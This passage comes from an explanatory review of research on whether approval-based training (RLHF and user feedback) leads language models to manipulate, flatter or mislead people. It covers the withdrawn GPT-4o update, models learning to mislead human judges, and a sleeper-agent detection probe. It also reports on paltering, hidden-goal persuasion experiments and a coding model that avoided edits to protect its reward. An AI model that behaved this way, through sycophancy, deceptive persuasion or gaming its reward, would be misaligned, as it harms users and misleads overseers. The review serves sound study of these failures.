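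A more serious gap is the limited evidence about longer conversations. The researchers tried training over as many as ten turns, but it became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with training over one or two. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. For now, the study provides evidence about behaviour that earns quick rewards, but not about slow attempts to change someone. Quick rewards were still enough to cause serious harm in therapy talk, which involved only one reply, so shortening the planning horizon would not have helped.

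Williams and colleagues repeated the experiments with Google's Gemma-2 models, which have 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour again rose significantly after training. They tuned the training less carefully for these models, so they regard the results as a lower bound.

The training method may matter more than earlier researchers expected when they argued that imperfect feedback would lead to manipulation under any method. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) found a more complicated pattern in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on versions of the therapy-talk, action-advice and politics tasks in which half the users were gameable.

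These experiments use GRPO, which generates several replies to the same message and reinforces those that score better than the others. GRPO mostly reinforces what a model already tends to say, so the model's earlier safety training is more likely to protect users than it is under KTO. KTO picks the best conversations from a large pool, so one rare harmful reply can have a strong effect.

In therapy talk, larger models exploited gameable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation (−1 would mean that every larger model exploited them less). In the other two settings, larger models exploited them more, with correlations of 0.81 for advice and 0.72 for politics.

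Eshuijs and colleagues then changed the advice setting step by step to resemble therapy talk. Giving the chatbot the role of a therapist was enough to stop larger models from exploiting users more than smaller ones did. The results came close to those for therapy talk only when the researchers also described the users' vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style between the two groups. Larger models seem to respond more cautiously to explicit warnings, but they are also better at noticing and exploiting a user's tone.

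The protection in therapy talk came from safety training rather than model size. Two models with about 7 billion parameters and no safety training exploited users about as much as the smallest safety-trained models did. In therapy talk and advice, models could also earn approval safely by asking the user questions, which raised their ratings. Feedback from gameable users permits harmful behaviour, but such behaviour is not always the only way to get a high score.

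These models are all small by 2026 standards, and their users were simulated too.

### Feedback from real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot with 70 billion parameters using real users' reactions. Users could attach a heart to replies from Meta AI, but did so for only about 0.1 per cent of messages. The researchers trained one model to predict which replies would get a heart, then used its predictions, along with scores for helpfulness and safety, to train the chatbot.

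In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28 per cent more hearts than a version without that reward. Its tone became more positive and bubbly, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. When trained too strongly to earn hearts, the chatbot repeatedly ended its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often used hearts to close a friendly conversation. The model that predicted hearts also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

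This partly answers the objection about simulated users, since approval from real users can work against safety and reward empty gestures. But an affectionate goodbye is far less harmful than advice to steal medicine, and the experiment does not show that real users would reward such advice.

A coding model provides a closer parallel to the silence about failed bookings. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, found that its model Composer had learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it didn't write could not lower its reward. Each question could seem reasonable without containing a false statement. The company noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

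### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users. It had also changed other things, including memory and how recent the training data were. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably added to the problem because it sometimes favours agreeable replies. In its first account, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

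The checks before release had mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and released the update because of the users' response. The trial had the same weakness as the reward, since both relied on approval as a sign that the model was serving people well.

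OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the effects. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

The GPT-4o case shows that feedback from real users can contribute to manipulative behaviour in a product that people depend on for personal advice. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the case doesn't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. GPT-4o was also far more capable than the models in the experiments, so its behaviour is little evidence of what a weak system can do.

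OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promising to block models with behavioural problems, even if users in trials liked them. Such tests might have caught this update, whose flattery was noticeable within days. They would be less reliable against a chatbot like the one in the 2 per cent experiment, which scored no worse on sycophancy tests than the original model.

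## Whether approval training teaches models to sound right instead of being right

A chatbot trained on users' reactions can earn approval by pleasing them, as OpenAI found before it withdrew its GPT-4o update. Developers also hire people to judge answers, and these judges usually try to reward correct ones. But a judge who has little time or cannot check the facts may approve a wrong answer because it is convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on this kind of approval made two small models more convincing but hardly more accurate. Other researchers have since found serious faults in the training, so the study supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests.

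### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards:

- The oracle reward is what the developers really want, such as a correct answer. Experts with unlimited time could usually supply it, but they cost too much to use throughout training.
- The human reward is the approval of one person with limited time.
- The training reward is a cheap automatic substitute for the human reward, usually a model that predicts people's judgements.

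Training directly raises only the training reward. If people are too easily impressed by a confident argument, a model that predicts their judgements will probably have the same weakness, so an output that exploits the training reward may also fool people. Wen and colleagues call this "unintended" sophistry, or U-Sophistry. They contrast it with I-Sophistry, in which researchers deliberately instruct or train a model to mislead.

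Exploiting the training reward does not always fool people. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a summarising program earned high automatic scores for barely readable summaries. They therefore tested their own models on human judges.

### The experiment with human judges

In the first task, Wen and colleagues trained two versions of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each version chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The reward for one version came from a model of people's judgements on this kind of question, and the reward for the other came from a general reward model based on the replies people preferred on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots.

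The second task was programming, with another 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Coder. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, an average of 34. To earn the training reward, it had to pass only the two simplest. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because the judges in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program.

The judges in the main study were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes and access to the passage, and 10 students who knew Python, who had ten minutes and could run the code. They earned more money for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

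| Setting | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted | Judgements that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. In the first, judges ended up doing worse than chance. The judges did not put in less effort, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code.

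After training, the question-answering model invented more plausible evidence, chose quotations that seemed to support its answer, and argued more consistently for one side. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the obvious errors that judges looked for first. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the original model's program. But the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote, while the original model's program failed the first one.

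Invented evidence is false, but a selective quotation can be accurate, and a program contains no claim about its own correctness. The programming model also did not need to predict what a judge would believe, because training rewarded it for passing simple tests and the judges relied on simple tests too.

Wen and colleagues also trained both models on the oracle reward. Correctness improved, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the problem.

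### Why a probe for planted sabotage failed

Developers might be able to detect misleading outputs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built one to detect "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They compared a model's activations when it answered yes to a question such as "Are you a helpful AI?" with its activations when it answered no, and used the difference to classify its code.

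Their probe scored 99.3 per cent on AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad example a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 50 per cent. Wen and colleagues replaced the simple comparison with a small neural network and tried many settings. Their version still worked well on the sleeper agent, but was little better than guessing on their own model.

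A likely explanation is that a sleeper agent has two modes, one for ordinary code and one for sabotage, and the probe can detect which is active. The model trained by RLHF may produce correct and incorrect programs in the same way, by writing code likely to pass a few simple tests. If so, it has no separate state for misleading people that a probe could find. Testing one type of probe on one small model cannot show that every probe would fail, but the result is a good reason not to rely on a detector tested only on planted sabotage.

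### The re-examination

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a blog post for the machine learning conference ICLR. They had originally wanted to extend the study. When they reran the question-answering experiment with the general reward, the training reward again rose but accuracy did not. However, their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

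Chandna and colleagues traced this to the training data. The code kept only a short opening from each passage, which usually left out the information needed to answer the question. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it classified about 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened ones as lacking that information. The reward models scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself. Without the passage, they could reward plausibility but had almost no way to reward accuracy.

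To fix these faults, Chandna and colleagues gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1 because it could process longer texts. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer, and improved the reward model's instructions. Accuracy then rose during training from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52 to about 50 per cent.

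They then ran the new setup with the shortened passages, and without showing the passage to the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage explains most of the improvement. But reward hacking, which they defined as the reward rising while accuracy falls, did not return. This does not fit their claim that the missing text caused all of the reward hacking in the original experiment, because the new model or the new instructions also made a difference. Their definition would also exclude a model that became more convincing while its accuracy stayed the same, which is close to what Wen and colleagues found with human judges.

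Chandna and colleagues reran only this setting and used no human judges. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, which strained their academic budget. They did not retrain the programming model, but they found the original code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Even so, they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

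They object to treating this study as evidence of how strong the incentive to mislead people is in standard RLHF, where paid annotators supply the feedback instead of the chatbot's own users. They do not dispute that training on human feedback creates such an incentive, or that this has happened in real products. Carroll had himself worked on the experiments with gameable users.

### The reply, and what survives

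Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique, published in December 2025, that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They said they had withheld the passage to imitate real judges, who often lack the time to check a long document. They still regarded the result as unintended, because they had not instructed the models to deceive, trained them on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it. They added that popular training software often shortens texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have to do the same.

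This answers the charge that they set out to produce deception, but it does not show that the setup was standard. The paper had presented its training as an ordinary RLHF pipeline. An appendix table lists the reward models' inputs, and the passage is not among them, but Chandna and colleagues point out that the paper never discusses this omission or the shortening. In the earlier experiments that Wen and colleagues cite as precedents, judges who could not read the whole text had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

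The human results are still informative because the critique concerns how the models learned, not how people judged them. Judges who had three minutes to consult the full passage accepted more wrong answers after the models were trained. The critique also weakens the programming result less, although the reward there was a rule the researchers designed rather than a model trained on human ratings. The correlation between the rule and the judges was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one judge and another.

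The question-answering result is now best read as showing that training can teach a model to argue convincingly for a guess when the model cannot find the right answer and its reward cannot detect whether the answer is correct. This is still relevant to weak systems, because a model that cannot find the right answer cannot be concealing it. But the experiment provides little evidence that RLHF has this effect when the model and its judges have the information they need.

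### When optimising approval increases agreement

Judges can also distort a model's training by preferring answers that agree with the user, which can produce sycophancy even when the model has all the relevant information. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out mathematically when this happens. It defines sycophancy as agreement with a false view the user has stated or implied. For example, if someone asks whether muscle can turn into fat and adds that they think it can, a sycophantic answer would be yes and a corrective one would be no.

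Their analysis describes an idealised form of RLHF, which raises the reward while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. It multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward, and β is the strength of the optimisation. The other symbols are:

- p, the probability that the original model agrees with the false view;
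- m₁, the average of e^(βr) over its agreeing answers;
- m₀, the same average over its corrective answers.

The probability of agreement changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

If the model sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects, everything in this formula except m₁ − m₀ is positive. Training therefore increases sycophancy exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀, that is, when agreeing answers have the higher average after exponential weighting.

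Suppose the original model agrees that muscle turns into fat 20 per cent of the time. Every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1, every correction earns 0, and β is 1. Then m₁ is about 2.72 and m₀ is 1, and the change is

0.2 × 0.8 × 1.72 / 1.34 ≈ 0.20

With β = 1, training raises the rate of agreement from 20 to about 40 per cent. With β = 2, the rate reaches about 65 per cent. But if the original model had agreed only 1 per cent of the time, training with β = 1 would have raised the rate to less than 3 per cent. A modest bias in the reward therefore does little to make a model sycophantic if it is already confident of the right answer.

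When β is small, m₁ is greater than m₀ if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Stronger optimisation gives more weight to rare answers with very high rewards, which can reverse the result. Suppose corrections always earn 1, while agreeing answers earn 4 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Agreement has the lower average reward, at 0.4. With β = 0.1, training reduces agreement from 20 to about 19 per cent, but with β = 1 it raises agreement to about 37 per cent. A developer who compared only average rewards would not expect the increase.

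Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in rewards to the people who compared the answers. Let P be the probability that raters prefer a particular agreeing answer to a particular correction. If the reward model reproduces these probabilities exactly, agreement has the higher average reward when the average of

log(P / (1 − P))

over all such pairs is positive. A majority preference for agreement is not enough. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is absurd. They choose agreement in 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but the average of the logarithms is about −0.09, so the reward model favours correction on average.

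Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suggest that shared mistakes should have the strongest effect when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. They have not tested this. If they are right, Chandna and colleagues' distinction between annotators and users would matter in practice, because thumbs-up ratings come from the users whose own views the model is responding to.

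Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions from existing tests and added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to agree and 64 when told to be accurate. Three publicly available reward models then scored the answers. The answers written to agree had the higher average reward for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts.

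The researchers then tested whether this difference predicted behaviour. They had a second model generate several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers increased, sycophancy became more common on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less common on the others. The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

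Corrections had the higher average reward for most prompts, so optimising for approval doesn't always make a model more sycophantic. The measured difference may partly reflect style, because an answer written to support the user may sound warmer or more assertive than a correction. The reward models had only 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and companies often use much larger ones.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers whenever the user's view is false. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in sycophancy is

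λ = log(m₁ / m₀) / β

or zero if m₁ is not greater than m₀. In the first example, λ is 1, which cancels the advantage of agreement and leaves the rate at 20 per cent. The penalty does not remove the sycophancy that the model already had. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model trained against an unreliable detector may learn to endorse the user's view in ways the detector misses. The researchers derived this correction mathematically but did not train a model with it.

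### Keeping track of the truth without reporting it

A model that argues for a guess, or agrees with whatever the user believes, may not be trying to deceive anyone. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a human equivalent in *On Bullshit* (1986). He argued that bullshitters want to affect their audience and do not care whether what they say is true, whereas liars pay attention to the truth because they want to lead people away from it. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues applied this idea to language models and tried to measure it.

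Their Bullshit Index compares what a model claims with what it appears to believe. To estimate belief, the researchers ask it a multiple-choice question and read off the probability it gives to a statement being true. They record the claim as 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says that the statement is false. The index is

1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the probabilities and the claims.

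Suppose a model gives two statements a probability of 0.9 and two others a probability of 0.1. If it calls the first two true and the others false, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it does the reverse, r is −1 and the index is still 0, because a consistent liar's claims also depend on its beliefs. If it calls one statement from each pair true and the other false, r is 0 and the index is 1. A high index therefore indicates indifference, and the sign of r separates honesty from lying. A model that always says yes would be completely indifferent, but the index is undefined for it because a correlation requires the claims to vary.

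Liang and colleagues used the index on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b in a simulated shop. Customers could see only the price of each product and had to ask the model about features such as screen resolution. The researchers varied whether the model had information that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, information that it lacked the feature, or neither. They compared each model before and after RLHF for immediate customer satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

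| What the model's information showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.285. The models' answers to the multiple-choice questions suggested that they could still identify the truth about the products almost as well as before, but the truth had less influence on what they told customers.

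This result avoids one of the problems in Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiment, because the model had the relevant facts in two of the three conditions. The customers, however, could not check its claims. Many of those claims were false, and any that contradicted the model's information would count as lies if the multiple-choice answers reveal what it believed. But the model made positive claims regardless of its information, which fits indifference to the truth better than a plan to mislead.

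RLHF also increased bullshit that was not outright false. Liang and colleagues used another AI model, o3-mini, to label four kinds. In the shop, paltering rose by 57.8 per cent, unverified claims by 55.6 per cent, empty rhetoric by 39.8 per cent and vague "weasel words" by 26.8 per cent. One of their examples of paltering is saying that an investment fund has historically had strong returns without mentioning its high risks.

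Paltering also became more harmful after RLHF. The researchers scored how well each customer's choice turned out and used a regression to estimate the effect of each kind of bullshit with the other three held constant. Paltering lowered the score by 0.49 before RLHF and by 0.89 afterwards, while the effect of unverified claims hardly changed, going from 0.58 to 0.53. The regression cannot prove that paltering caused the worse choices, because the model may have paltered more often when the available products were poor. But the estimates suggest that a fact-checker looking only for false or unsupported claims would miss the most damaging kind of answer.

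The increases were much smaller outside the shop. Paltering rose by about 7.9 per cent across 2,400 situations involving 100 kinds of AI assistant, and by 4.1 per cent on political questions. Telling GPT-4o-mini to reason before answering also increased paltering, by 11.5 per cent, and empty rhetoric, by 20.9 per cent. Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot had also misled users even when it wrote out its reasoning.

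These figures depend on labels that people often disagree on. In Liang and colleagues' tests with human participants, agreement scored between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge matched the majority view 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and always matched it when at least 80 per cent of participants agreed. Paltering is especially hard to label because its definition includes an intention to mislead, and the judge saw only the text. The measurements can therefore show that misleading selections of facts became more common after RLHF, but not whether the models chose those facts by predicting what customers would infer.

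## Whether influence without false statements works on people

Most of the training experiments used simulated users, but several research groups have tested AI persuasion on real people. These groups used strong models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro, and told them to persuade. The results show how far such influence can move people, but not whether a weak system would learn to use it without being told to.

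### Persuading with and without manipulative tactics

The largest of these projects comes from Google DeepMind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant faced a choice about public policy, finance or health. For example, some considered whether police should use live facial recognition, and others divided imaginary savings between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, people chose between two fictional supplements.

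Participants rated their view on a topic from 0 to 100, learned more about it, and rated their view again. About a third read six cards that favoured one side, and the rest chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The model always had a hidden goal, such as making the participant oppose a policy. One version was also instructed to use specific manipulative tactics. The other was instructed not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant, and its instructions did not mention tactics.

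The researchers counted how many people switched to the side the model or cards favoured, and how many who were neutral or already on that side moved much further towards it. They also offered participants a first step, such as signing a petition or talking to an adviser, and a chance to commit part of their bonus payment.

The table shows odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. A ratio of 2 means the odds were twice as high among people who talked to the model as among people who read the cards. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between the two groups.

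| Domain and instructions | Switched sides | Strengthened view | Took a first step | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, told to use tactics | 2.10* | 1.46* | 1.34* | 1.25 |
| Policy, told not to deceive | 1.83* | 1.39* | 1.25* | 1.25 |
| Finance, told to use tactics | 3.44* | 4.76* | 1.20 | 1.52* |
| Finance, told not to deceive | 3.05* | 3.53* | 1.16 | 1.38* |
| Health, told to use tactics | 1.42* | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.16 |
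| Health, told not to deceive | 0.79 | 0.73* | 1.05 | 1.02 |

In finance, among people who could switch sides, 35 per cent of card readers did so, compared with 62 per cent of those who used the model told not to deceive and 65 per cent of those who used the model told to use tactics. Across policy and finance, the two versions of the model differed significantly on only one of eight measures, the strengthening of existing views in finance.

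The results for health were different. The version told to use tactics changed more beliefs, while the other did no better than the cards and was worse at strengthening views. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on health topics made it less engaging, and participants did find it repetitive and less knowledgeable. The health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were also unusually persuasive. Participants in India often responded differently from those in Britain and the United States.

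Akbulut and colleagues distinguish a model's propensity to manipulate, which is how often it uses manipulative tactics, from its efficacy, which is how often it changes beliefs or behaviour. To measure propensity, they had another model search the policy conversations for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt;
- appeals to fear;
- maligning other people or groups;
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the participant;
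- casting doubt on the participant's own perception;
- false promises;
- pressure to conform;
- false urgency or scarcity.

The model told to use manipulative tactics included at least one manipulative cue in 30.3 per cent of its replies, compared with 8.8 per cent for the other model. But the more manipulative model was not significantly better at changing people's policy views or actions.

One possible reason is that some tactics put people off. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to produce less change, while those that maligned others or cast doubt on people and institutions tended to produce more. These correlations do not prove that guilt backfires, because the model may have used guilt when a participant was already resisting. The cue counts are also imprecise, since the judging model was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples but only 57 per cent on a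 set chosen to be difficult.

A simpler explanation is that both versions gave people a series of one-sided arguments, and those arguments caused most of the influence. Either way, a developer can't conclude that a model has little influence just because it uses few manipulative phrases.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025). Their 233 participants asked GPT-4o for advice on purchases or emotional problems. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. For someone choosing a fitness tracker, the harmful options might be a cheap product that could not be verified, one that cost too much, and one that required a subscription.

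A neutral adviser tried to help the user. A manipulative adviser earned 100 points for steering the user to one harmful option, 50 for another and none for the good option. A third adviser had the same scoring rule and a list of psychological strategies.

People shifted to a harmful option in about 60 per cent of purchase decisions with either manipulative adviser, compared with 28 per cent with the neutral one. For emotional problems, the figures were about 42 and 13 per cent. Sabour and colleagues found no clear overall advantage from adding the strategies.

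A hidden objective may still need tactics to work. The instructions told both manipulative advisers to reason about each user's beliefs, emotions and personality, including weaknesses, so the adviser without the list could devise its own tactics. Devising them takes much of the deceptive competence that a weak system lacks. The choices were also hypothetical, and people may be more careful with their own money.

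### What a persuader loses by having to be accurate

Sabour and colleagues classified the tactics of the adviser that had the list. Its most common tactic, an appeal to pleasant feelings, appeared in 30 per cent of its replies about purchases and 46 per cent of those about emotional problems. It fabricated information in only 3.9 and 1.9 per cent of these replies, respectively. Of its main tactics, only fabrication always involves a falsehood. Urgency involves one if the deadline is invented, but charm, guilt and diversion can all work with true statements.

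Fabrication may matter more than these low percentages suggest, because one false claim can decide the outcome of a conversation. If fabrications were spread evenly, about a third of purchase conversations with ten replies would contain at least one. Measuring the effect of false claims requires an experiment that removes them.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in one of four experiments, which together had 3,996 American participants. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then talked to a model that argued for or against the theory. Another AI model with web access checked the factual claims.

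The first three experiments used GPT-4o. The table shows the average change in belief and how many of the checked claims were false when the model argued for the theory.

| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | False claims when arguing for it | Arguing against the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to lie | +13.6 points | 26.5% | −12.1 points |
| Standard, free to lie | +11.9 points | 22.8% | −12.9 points |
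| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 points | 5.9% | −11.0 points |

The accuracy instruction cut the model's ability to promote conspiracy theories by about three-fifths, with little effect on its ability to argue against them. Part of the drop came from the 14.8 per cent of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it began to list accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations.

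When the model did argue for the theory, it produced a rise of nearly 8 points, which was 64 per cent of the standard version's effect and 57 per cent of the effect of the version without safeguards. By this reckoning, slightly more than half of the fall from 11.9 to 4.6 points came from weaker persuasion, and the rest from the model refusing or changing sides.

Neither percentage cleanly measures what falsehood adds. The model may have been more likely to defend theories that had more true evidence behind them, which would make accurate persuasion look stronger than it is. On the other hand, telling a model to be accurate may lead it not only to drop false claims but also to add context and express doubt, which would make its argument less one-sided.

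Other results suggest that false claims matter less than the instruction's effect implies. When the standard model was free to lie, the most accurate quarter of its conversations still raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as the average. In the fourth experiment, the researchers allowed newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims 40.7 per cent of the time and raised belief by 23.2 points. Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro made false claims more than 80 per cent of the time but raised belief by 20.9 and 16.1 points. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that honesty helped Claude, but it does show that making more false claims did not guarantee a larger effect.

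Costello and colleagues conclude that the model told to be accurate appears to palter. It can emphasise suggestive facts, omit context, or put true claims side by side so that they imply a false conclusion.

A misleading argument made of true claims may be harder to correct than a false claim. After the conversations that promoted a theory, a second chatbot told participants that the first had misled them and rebutted its false claims. This brought their belief in the theory below where it had started. If the first chatbot had used only true claims, the correction would have had to supply the missing context instead.

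Developers can do more than forbid false statements. When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 did so in only about a fifth of conversations and usually argued against it, so belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average.

### Whether hiding the aim makes persuasion stronger

In the DeepMind experiments, both versions of the model had a hidden goal, so comparing them does not show the effect of hiding it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that compared hidden and open persuasion in the same group of people. The researchers built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who got used to it for four weeks before the main test began.

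For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version of the chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only where it fitted naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

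Eight weeks of hidden argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the hidden argument would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

Most of the difference probably comes from how much argument people encountered. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations with the people it was trying to influence, and after five weeks only a third of them had seen it mentioned. The researchers then gave all users an economic news story and suggested economic topics, but 40 per cent of the target group never encountered the argument. When it appeared, the sentences naming basic income came to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

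Low exposure does not fully explain the small effect. Adjusting for people who never received the argument raises the estimated effect to only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations suggested more opportunities to raise the subject encountered it more often, but their views changed no more than other people's.

Timing may explain some of the remaining gap. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, whereas the hidden remarks could be weeks old by the time their effect was measured. Among participants who had discussed a suitable topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, the hidden version's effect was 0.099, though this group was not randomly selected. The researchers planned a follow-up survey four weeks later but did not run it, so the experiment did not measure how long the effect of the open conversation lasted.

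In an earlier test on the same platform, researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media and secretly told it to be either positive or balanced. The positive version moved views by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The effect was about five times that of the hidden remarks on basic income, although the chatbot's instructions were secret in both cases. The topics and comparison groups were different, but the result suggests that the remarks on basic income had a weak effect mainly because they were brief and rare, not because the instructions were secret.

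The open conversation also shows that persuasion can work without being covert. It changed people's views even though they were far more likely than a comparison group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, by 1.55 standard deviations. Similarly, in Sabour and colleagues' purchase scenarios, 29 per cent of people who used the manipulative adviser with listed strategies mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13 per cent of those who used the other manipulative adviser, but the first adviser was no less effective.

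Secrecy might still help a persuader keep its audience. Users who saw even the brief remarks were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they sent about as many messages as other users. A company that argued openly and often would probably lose more users.

Velez and colleagues also compared whether people would probably prefer a passing remark or open advocacy. They took 437 opening messages from real conversations in which the chatbot had raised basic income, and generated an openly persuasive reply to each. A reward model of the kind used in RLHF rated the original replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the openly persuasive ones. The gap was 0.76 where the openly persuasive reply also mentioned basic income. Training on approval might therefore favour a passing remark over open advocacy, even if the remark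 persuades fewer people. The comparison does not show that such training would favour persuasion over a plain answer.

### Loss of autonomy in ordinary conversations

People also use chatbots that nobody has told to persuade them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs of lost autonomy. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, used other AI models to classify the conversations so that no person had to read them.

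The researchers looked for three kinds of harm: false beliefs, value judgements that are not really the user's own, and actions that conflict with the user's values. A single transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so they mainly rated the potential for harm, from none to severe. For false beliefs, failing to correct a wrong statistic counted as mild, validating a questionable belief as moderate, and confirming a delusion or giving fabricated information as severe.

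Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two harms was rarer but still above one in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, the rate for false beliefs would mean about 76,000 such conversations daily.

Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5 per cent of those on health or on society and culture. The rate was below 1 per cent for software development.

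The researchers also looked for evidence of actual harm, and found that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018 per cent. For example, some people sent messages that Claude had written for them and came back to say "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since most people who regret such a message have no reason to tell the chatbot. They found no confirmed cases involving value judgements, which are especially hard to detect this way.

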